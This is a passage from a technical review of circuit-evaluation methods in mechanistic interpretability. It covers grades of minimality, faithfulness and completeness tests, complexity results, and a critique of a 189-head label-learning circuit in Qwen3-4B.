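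Their minimality criterion requires that ablating any single member of the circuit leave performance at least a set amount below the full model's. That amount is the same as their tolerance for faithfulness, which is ten percentage points for accuracy. Because the comparison is with the full model and not with the intact circuit, a member that contributes very little can pass. If the circuit is already nine points below the model, a member passes if removing it lowers accuracy by one more point.

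van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits, of which 13 met their criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They give no separate minimality results, since the search enforces it. The circuits are large, at 40–78% of the model's components. They suggest that a vocabulary of only about 20 tokens forces the model to spread its encoding of complex formulas over many components.

When components are redundant, there may be no circuit that meets all three of these criteria. Van Breda and Acar use the complement test for completeness, and in the threshold vote a circuit needs at least seven heads to pass it. But a circuit that is faithful and minimal in the plain sense has exactly four. In general, if any k of n identical heads are enough, a circuit can meet all three criteria only when k is more than half of n.

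Circuits in their experiments failed mainly for a different reason, however. Seven of the 12 circuits they discuss in detail failed the completeness test. In six of those seven cases, the model still produced the operator more than a quarter of the time with every component ablated. The ablation had left too much information in place for any circuit to pass.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no condition, such as a gap below some tolerance, and call a removal "breaking" if the circuit no longer meets that condition.

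They illustrate the grades with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels with v₃ and v₄ cancels with v₅, which leaves x₂ as the output. A circuit is faithful if it gives x₂ for every input.

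| Grade | Requirement beyond faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular member breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | v₁ |

Removing components one at a time can miss a group that is unnecessary, as the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows. Without v₁, the output is always 0. Without v₂ or v₃, the remaining copy of x₁ is no longer cancelled, so it corrupts the output. Removing any one component therefore breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right output on its own.

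Local minimality is the plain definition with a yes-or-no score. It can wrongly reject voters that do the same job and wrongly accept pairs that only cancel each other. It could also accept two attention heads that write opposite amounts to the residual stream. Conditional minimality doesn't help with such pairs, because they already pass when K is empty.

For the threshold vote, the full set of ten heads is not even quasi-minimal, since no single removal breaks it. Any of the 210 four-head circuits reaches all four grades, so even a proof of the strongest grade doesn't single out one circuit or establish anything about the heads left out.

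The backup version shows that the two strongest grades of minimality differ. Suppose a circuit counts as faithful if it scores at least 8. The five backups alone score exactly 8, and removing any of them lowers the score below 8, so they form a subset-minimal circuit. That circuit is not cardinally minimal, because a smaller circuit of four primaries also scores 8.

### How much work each grade takes

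Quasi-minimality, the weakest grade, also takes the least computation to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced it in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* and showed that a form of binary search can reach it. One way to picture the search is to put the components in a fixed order and look for a breaking point, a component whose addition to those before it makes the set faithful. Halving the range each time makes the search very fast, but some of the components before the breaking point may contribute nothing.

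| Search | Grade it reaches | Approximate number of faithfulness checks for 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | 15 |
| Removing components in one pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | 32,000 |
| Repeating the pass until nothing more can go | Locally minimal | Up to 1 billion |

The edge count is that of GPT-2 small, and the figures ignore constant factors.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If removing a component makes the circuit unfaithful, removing it later from a smaller circuit must do so too, so there is no need to check it again.

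The threshold vote is monotonic, but the usual faithfulness tests on real models are not. The gap between the naive IOI circuit and the full model was 0.1, and adding 13 heads increased it to 0.46. With a tolerance of 0.3, the smaller circuit would be faithful and the larger one wouldn't. A search such as ACDC therefore isn't guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

Hadad and colleagues find a cardinally minimal circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Under monotonicity, the smallest set that shares at least one member with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. In the threshold vote, every group of seven heads is a blocking set, because removing them leaves only three. A set that overlaps with all 120 such groups needs at least four heads, the size of the smallest circuit.

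Redundancy makes this method computationally demanding, because blocking sets have to be large when many components can replace one another. Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets of up to three components in their experiments. On the threshold vote, that search would find none, so its lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit would be zero.

### What the guarantees cover

Most faithfulness tests use a finite sample of prompts and reference values. Hadad and colleagues instead use software that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. They use it to prove two properties, input robustness and patching robustness. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every small change to the given inputs. Patching robustness means that it stays within the tolerance for every value the ablated components could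 take over a region of inputs.

If a circuit must meet both conditions, faithfulness is monotonic under two assumptions. The first is that the region for the ablated components includes the region for the inputs. The second is that the allowed reference values include any mixture of values that the components could take on different inputs. A single pass then finds a circuit that is provably subset-minimal.

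Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small image models, treating individual neurons or image filters as components. They compared circuits found by ordinary sampling with circuits found by their method.

| Requirement | Circuits from ordinary tests that met it | Circuits from the provable method that met it | Average time per circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | 10–47% | 100% | 3–50 minutes |
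| Patching robustness | 33–63% | 100% | 3–90 minutes |

The circuits with proofs were about as large as the ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, for example, the input-robust circuits had 16 neurons on average, compared with 13 for the ordinary ones. Ordinary circuits took less than a second to find. Their low pass rates show a weakness in the usual tests, since a circuit can match the model on every sampled input and still fail on another input very close to one of them.

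The guarantees apply only to the chosen regions and tolerance. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and they did not test any language models. A proof also doesn't show that a search on other data would find the same circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) makes this distinction and studies how the discovered circuit depends on the dataset.

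### Why exact searches don't scale

Faster software alone is unlikely to remove these limits. Adolfi and colleagues studied circuit search in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. They proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

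The search remains hard even when it is restricted to shallow networks, and many kinds of search remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Some other kinds belong to a class that researchers believe is even harder.

These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast methods for particular trained networks. Finding the smallest set that overlaps with every blocking set is also NP-hard, yet Hadad and colleagues did it for small image models with standard software. For larger networks, an evaluator should be sceptical of any claim that a circuit is the smallest possible unless it comes with a proof. Showing that a search could remove nothing more from the circuit is a much weaker result.

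Adolfi and colleagues also define two quantities that concern redundancy directly. A necessary circuit consists of the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. In the threshold vote it would be empty, because no head belongs to all 210 four-head circuits. Circuit robustness concerns how many components an evaluator can remove, whichever ones they are, without breaking the behaviour. In the threshold vote, any six heads can be removed. Together, the two quantities describe the vote better than any single minimal circuit does, because they show that no head is indispensable and how many heads can be lost.

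### Comparing members with randomly added edges

Shi and colleagues replace the arbitrary cut-off in the plain test with a statistical comparison. To test an edge, they remove it from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in score over the prompts. They then add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change again. Repeating this with 1,000 to 10,000 random edges shows how large an effect an unnecessary edge typically has. An edge counts as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect exceeds the effects of fewer than 90% of the random edges. The significance level is 5%, corrected for testing many edges.

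They tested six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known, and both passed. So did a circuit for repeating earlier text in a two-layer model. The IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, both in GPT-2 small, failed. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The result for the sixth circuit, which predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions, is unclear. They describe it as minimal in the main text but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges have a significant effect.

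Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the least effect. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness.

This doesn't show that the removed edges were idle, since an evaluator could remove six of the ten voters in the same way. The evaluator could help distinguish redundant edges from idle ones with one more run, putting the removed edges back and removing the ones it had kept. In the threshold vote, the six returned heads would score 10, while six idle heads would score 0. A low score would be harder to interpret in a real circuit, because the kept edges might include some that every route needs.

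The test can also fail when the circuit is incomplete, because it assumes that a randomly added path is unnecessary. Suppose the heads are additive and the circuit omits several of them. If more than 10% of the random additions are omitted heads with the same effect as the members, no member can have a larger effect than 90% of the additions. The test then labels every member unnecessary, even though the circuit's fault is that it is missing heads.

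### Other statistical tests of the same circuits

In the first of four further tests, Shi and colleagues counted how often a circuit scored higher than the full model. If the two were equivalent, this should happen on about half of the prompts. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3–10%. The test is very strict, because a circuit that was always worse by a negligible amount would never outscore the model.

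The second test checks whether the model's scores with and without the circuit are statistically independent. Among the circuits from trained models, only the text-repeating circuit passed. The IOI circuit's failure is consistent with the completeness results, which also suggested that the rest of the model can do part of the task.

The third test compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits of various sizes. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues also check for substitutes. If only the proposed circuit can do the task, a random circuit should succeed about as often as it contains the whole proposed circuit. In the threshold vote, a random set of five heads contains a given four-head circuit only 2.4% of the time but always scores 10, so this check would reveal the redundancy.

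Shi and colleagues found that the two rates followed roughly similar curves for the published circuits. This is weak evidence against widespread substitutes, because they compared the curves by eye and because a random circuit can contain a working substitute and still fail when other edges interfere with it.

The last test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random, equally large set of edges from the rest of the model. Removing the circuit did more damage for all four circuits from trained models. However, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when using resampling, though not when using zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

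### Choosing a definition

The plain definition suits someone who wants a small subset that works, for example to study one complete route from input to output or to run a smaller network. A subset-minimal circuit is better because it also excludes pairs of components whose effects cancel. The result should be called *a* minimal circuit, because searching the components in a different order will often find another.

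Conditional minimality suits someone who wants a list of everything that contributes. It also needs a completeness test, because a circuit with only four of ten redundant components passes as easily as one with all ten. For each member, the evaluator should report the set K of other members removed first, the size and direction of the effect, and the effect when K is empty. Readers can then separate heads the circuit always needs from those that matter only when others are missing. Whether backups belong on the list depends on whether it should cover only what the model does normally or also what it can do when damaged.

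The smallest removal that disables the behaviour is a minimal blocking set, such as any seven heads of the threshold vote. Removing a minimal circuit can leave substitutes that preserve the behaviour, while removing every contributor can take out more components than necessary.

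## A full assessment of a circuit built from many weak heads

Gao and Gao applied versions of most of these tests to one circuit, in a preprint on how language models learn labels from examples. Their circuit grew to 189 attention heads, almost none of which matters much alone.

### The task and the heads

In Gao and Gao's invented-label task, an arrow separates each example sentence from its label. One prompt gives the label "foo" to sentences about food and "bar" to praise for films and books. The prompt ends with an unlabelled sentence (the query) and another arrow, after which the model should give the right label. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model has to work out their meaning from the prompt. Most results come from the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 32 heads each. They repeated many of the tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

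They score a prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. For one-token labels, this equals the logit difference. With twelve examples, Qwen's average margin is only 0.68 nats, which makes the right label about twice as likely as the wrong one. An effect of 0.1 nats is therefore 15% of that average.

In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty middle-layer heads, called writers, copy the class of each example sentence to the label after it. At the final arrow, about ninety heads in higher layers, called readers, attend to labels whose class matches the query's and copy those labels. Copier heads in the last six layers turn much of the result into logits. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, write against the label that came last, which offsets the readers' bias toward later examples.

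Gao and Gao calculate a minimum of seven heads by assuming that each head directly contributes at most 0.2 nats to a margin of 1.3 nats. The average margin is only 0.68 nats, which gives a minimum of four heads, while 1.33 nats is how far the margin moves when the query changes class. The actual number of heads is much larger, since 14 heads account for half of the 1.33-nat change and 46 account for 80%.

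The bound applies only to direct effects, and a head can have a larger effect by influencing later heads. Heads 22.10 and 23.26 supply the query's class to the readers. When Gao and Gao replaced these two heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt whose query had the other class, the margin fell by 0.53 nats. It fell by only 0.01 nats when they also held the later attention queries and the late MLP blocks at their normal values. So the bound explains why many heads must write the answer, but not why the model needs ninety readers to collect it.

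### Removing heads singly and together

Gao and Gao ranked heads on one set of prompts, then removed the top-ranked heads together on a fresh set. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Random heads in Qwen | Llama-3.2-3B | Random heads in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single reader | −0.09 | – | −0.09 | – |
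| Strongest single brake | +0.13 | – | +0.12 | – |
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The Llama brakes are the clearest case. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads in layers 16–27 one at a time. No removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by at most 0.03 nats. A search with a cut-off of 0.15 nats would have found no heads, yet removing 24 of these heads together raised the margin by 1.90 nats.

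The brakes' joint effect is probably larger than the sum of their separate effects. Only 17 heads had an effect above 0.03, and at least one of those was a reader. Even if the other 16 were all brakes with the maximum effect of 0.12, and eight more brakes had an effect of 0.03 each, the sum would be 2.16. The true sum is probably far lower, which suggests that when one brake is missing, the others partly compensate.

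The evidence for Llama's readers is weaker. The 95% interval for the effect of removing twenty of them runs from −1.01 to −0.12. With six examples instead of twelve, removing them had no detectable effect, while removing the brakes still raised the margin by 0.57 nats.

Qwen's margin is higher without the components that suppress it, but this doesn't mean the model works better, because it then favours whichever label came last. Such dependence on order may not show up in the average margin. In the intact model, rearranging the examples left the average unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

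Adding up the effects of removing single heads can also make an important group look unimportant. Gao and Gao tested a group of heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen with the labels "quil" and "zorp". The heads' separate effects nearly cancelled, summing to a loss of 0.01 nats, but removing the whole group lowered the margin by 0.36 nats. Removing some of these heads alone raised the margin, but removing them no longer helped once the others were gone.

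The sizes of the two populations depend on how one counts. The figure of about ninety readers comes from attention patterns. Gao and Gao later removed each of the 640 heads in Qwen's upper layers on its own and counted every head whose 95% interval excluded zero. This gave 89 readers and 56 brakes, more than twice the original number of brakes. More prompts would narrow the intervals and probably raise both counts. However, they describe no correction for multiple tests, and without one, up to 16 heads with no effect would be counted in each direction by chance. The problem is worse in the smallest model of the family, where they tested 288 heads and counted 13 brakes, about seven of which could be due to chance.

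### Keeping only the named heads

For the faithfulness test, Gao and Gao started with 67 heads from all the classes they had named, including the twenty top-ranked readers. They kept these heads and the late MLP blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the query position, which is the final arrow. The model ran normally at all earlier positions.

This makes the test much easier to pass than one that ablates the same heads throughout the prompt. The heads that store the classes do so at the example labels, where every head keeps running whether or not it belongs to the circuit. The test therefore shows whether the circuit's heads can read the stored classes and produce an answer, but not whether they can store them.

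Separate patching experiments support the storage stage. When Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats. Copying only the changed attention keys at the labels in layers 21–29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with a different one from the same class changed the margin by just 0.08 nats, so the effect comes from the class and not the wording.

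When the reference value was an average over ordinary text, the named heads scored about the same as a random set of heads or no heads. A reference value matched to the task made it possible to rank the sets.

The dataset stored each prompt next to a copy with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. Gao and Gao first took the replacement outputs from the next prompt, and these contained helpful information because its correct class was the same as the original prompt's. The 79-head version of the circuit seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on the labels "foo" and "bar" when tested this way. With replacements from a different prompt that used the same labels, it fell 0.28 nats short.

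The circuit reached 79 heads after two searches. Gao and Gao first removed the 256 heads in layers 20–27 one at a time and found eight that they had missed, including four readers, which they added to the circuit. They then tested all 640 heads in the first twenty layers. Only one removal worsened performance by more than 0.03 nats, but they added the four heads with the largest effects.

The eight heads added from layers 20–27 seem to have helped a lot. Before the search, removing all the unnamed heads in those layers lowered performance by 0.67 nats with "quil" and "zorp", compared with 0.10 afterwards. But the second measurement also used the corrected reference value, so the new heads may not explain the whole improvement.

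The final 110 heads came from prompts whose labels had a meaning of their own, such as "animal" and "food". Many more heads could copy a familiar word than an invented one. Adding them brought the circuit to 189 heads, or 16% of the model's total. The results with resampling were:

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Margin with quil/zorp | Gap to the model | Margin with foo/bar | Gap to the model |
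|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.14 | – | 0.55 | – |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | 0.98 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| No heads | 0.19 | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.69 |

The 79-head circuit keeps about 60% of the margin with the labels "quil" and "zorp" but only 49% with "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao describe it as keeping about 60% with both pairs.

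### A circuit that outscores the model

The 189-head circuit's margin exceeds the intact model's margin by 1.26 nats with one pair of labels and 0.89 with the other. Gao and Gao present this as a success because the circuit alone does better than the model. Judged by the absolute gap from the model's margin, the circuit is less faithful than the 79-head circuit, and even less faithful than keeping no heads.

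*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses a separate metric for each of these two ideas of success. The circuit performance ratio rises with the circuit's task score, while the circuit–model distance is best at zero and worsens if the circuit scores either above or below the model. Both metrics combine results from circuits of several sizes, but the same distinction applies to a single circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance when the aim is to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour. Gao and Gao have that aim, so the absolute gap matters more here.

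The circuit scores too high because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. With "quil" and "zorp", removing the remaining heads of layers 20–27 raised the margin by 0.99 nats, and removing those of layers 28–35 raised it by 0.65. The search of layers 16–27 had selected heads whose removal lowered the margin, so it would have missed heads that slightly reduce the margin. Hanna and Mueller's garden path circuit scored too high for much the same reason.

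It is also unclear whether the larger circuit corrects for the order of the examples as well as the model does. Leaving out many weak brakes could raise the average margin while making the circuit depend more on which label came last. Comparing the circuit and the model on the same examples in several orders would settle this.

The contribution of the 110 added heads can also depend heavily on context. Gao and Gao found that these heads barely mattered in the intact model on prompts with invented labels. But adding them to the 79-head circuit raised its margin by 1.73 nats with the labels "quil" and "zorp" and by 1.17 nats with "foo" and "bar".

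### What "complete" means here

Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that removing the other heads in those layers doesn't lower the margin. This standard ignores omitted heads that oppose the answer, even when their joint effect is nearly as large as the intact margin. Wang and colleagues' definition also counts the effect of such heads, and it gives the circuit an incompleteness score of 1.26 before any part of the circuit is removed.

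They also use "completeness" for a check that each named group keeps its effect on new prompts. Passing this check is evidence against overfitting, but the check can't detect missing heads.

They report none of the subset tests from the IOI study. Removing the twenty readers from both the circuit and the model would be a good start. With "quil" and "zorp", the model's margin minus the circuit's is −1.26 nats before the removal. If the difference rose afterward, that would suggest that heads outside the circuit can replace some of the readers.

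The experiment closest to the complement test used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Removing the same 189 heads at the final arrow reduced performance by 1.00 nats with "quil" and "zorp" and by 0.61 with "foo" and "bar". Removing every head reduced it by 1.00 and 0.60. On average, then, the 963 heads outside the circuit contributed nothing without it. As with seven of the ten voters in the threshold example, this doesn't show that they contribute nothing when the circuit is present.

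### Populations and directions in place of a minimal set

No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model, so the circuit fails plain minimality. Gao and Gao did not run the conditional test, which first removes other members. They argue that the 0.2-nat bound means no single head is responsible for the answer. This is true of direct effects, but a minimal circuit can have many members. In the additive version of the ten-head example, all ten heads pass the plain test even though each supplies only a tenth of the score.

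The harder problem in Qwen is choosing a cut-off for membership. Layers 20–27 contain 33 of the original 67 heads. Removing one head at a time worsened performance by more than 0.02 nats for only 11 of those 33, and for 17 heads outside the circuit. The IOI study's 1% cut-off would be about 0.01 nats here, and as many as 63 outside heads had effects at least that large in either direction. The list of members would therefore depend heavily on the cut-off.

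Gao and Gao instead report these groups as populations and describe them by directions, which are vectors in the residual stream. Projecting the stream onto a direction measures how much of the signal points that way. An evaluator can then test the signal a population shares without deciding exactly which heads are in the population.

No single writer head carried more than 5% of the effect of changing an example's class, but the top twenty together carried 64–92%. Removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. But the writers' outputs lay along one direction for each task. Gao and Gao also tested classes that the model could not learn from examples, such as word parity. When they added the direction by hand at both the matching labels and the query, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of those places, or adding random directions,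 had little effect.

Directions can also test a connection between groups of heads. A reader's weights determine which change in the stream at the final arrow would shift its attention towards one class. Gao and Gao calculated these directions for the readers in layers 24–29 and compared them with the output of heads 22.10 and 23.26. The space spanned by the readers' directions contained 64% of that output's squared length, compared with 4% for a random space of the same dimension. The two heads write the query's class in a form that many readers can use, although the signal doesn't line up with any single reader's direction.

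Finding a direction that encodes something doesn't prove that the model uses it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7–8 billion parameters. Researchers often assign a role to a head when removing it damages a behaviour, its output encodes the relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the damage. Quirke tested whether such outputs could also transfer the computation to another prompt, and found no clean transfer. In one model, intervening on a direction that strongly encoded the required operation did not change the answer as intended.

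Quirke used prompts with the same answer as a control, and Gao and Gao did the same by replacing a sentence with another from its class. They also added directions at the strength found in the model's own activity and compared them with random directions of equal length. These controls strengthen their case, but we still can't tell from a direction how many heads produce it or whether those heads are interchangeable.

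### Amplifying three readers

If the readers were copies of one another, a few of them with larger outputs should be able to replace the rest. Gao and Gao tested this with three readers (22.20, 24.21 and 29.11) from the group of twenty.

| Change to the model | Margin change with quil/zorp | Margin change with foo/bar |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers doubled | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Three random heads doubled | +0.04 | +0.03 |
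| Other 17 readers removed | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Other 17 removed and the three multiplied by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

The amplified readers recovered 48% of the loss with "quil" and "zorp" but only 12% with "foo" and "bar". The 48% is less decisive than it looks, because twenty identical heads would give a similar result. If each contributed one unit, removing 17 heads would remove 17 units, and multiplying the other three by four would restore nine, or 53% of the loss.

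However, doubling these three readers gives a better idea of what they can do. It added 0.40 nats, so multiplying them by four should add about 1.20 if their effects scale linearly. That is more than the 0.89 lost, but the actual recovery was 0.43. With "foo" and "bar", the expected gain was 0.75 and the recovery was 0.06. The three readers are much less useful without the other seventeen, so the twenty are not identical voters.

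Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that the three amplified readers lack. Attention patterns fit this explanation, since even the three amplified readers respond to different signals. When the researchers removed sixteen early heads that detect repeated labels, reader 29.11 shifted attention from the labels to the start of the prompt, but 22.20 and 24.21 did not.

Part of the shortfall could still come from the amplification. Multiplying the three readers' outputs by eight lowered the intact model's margin by 0.56 nats with one pair of labels and 0.84 with the other, so very large outputs disrupt later layers. A gentler experiment would remove ten of the twenty readers and only double the outputs of the other ten. If the readers were identical and their outputs simply added, the margin would stay the same. Repeating this with different halves would show which readers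 can replace others.

### What an evaluator should report

For a circuit like this one, an evaluator should report:

- the intact model's score and its unit, along with any large variation that the average hides, such as the effect of example order
- the token positions where ablation took place, and the parts of the model that kept running normally
- the exact source of the reference values, with scores for random heads and no heads under the same reference
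- the circuit's score and its signed gap to the model, and whether the aim was a high score or a close match
- the rule for including a head, the number of heads tested and the number expected to pass by chance
- the joint effect of each group on new prompts, next to its largest single-head effect and the effect of matched random heads
- the subsets removed from both circuit and model, or a plain statement that nobody ran this test
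- for each direction, its effect at the model's normal strength, with random directions and same-answer prompts as controls
- whether part of a population can replace the rest, and how much amplification that takes
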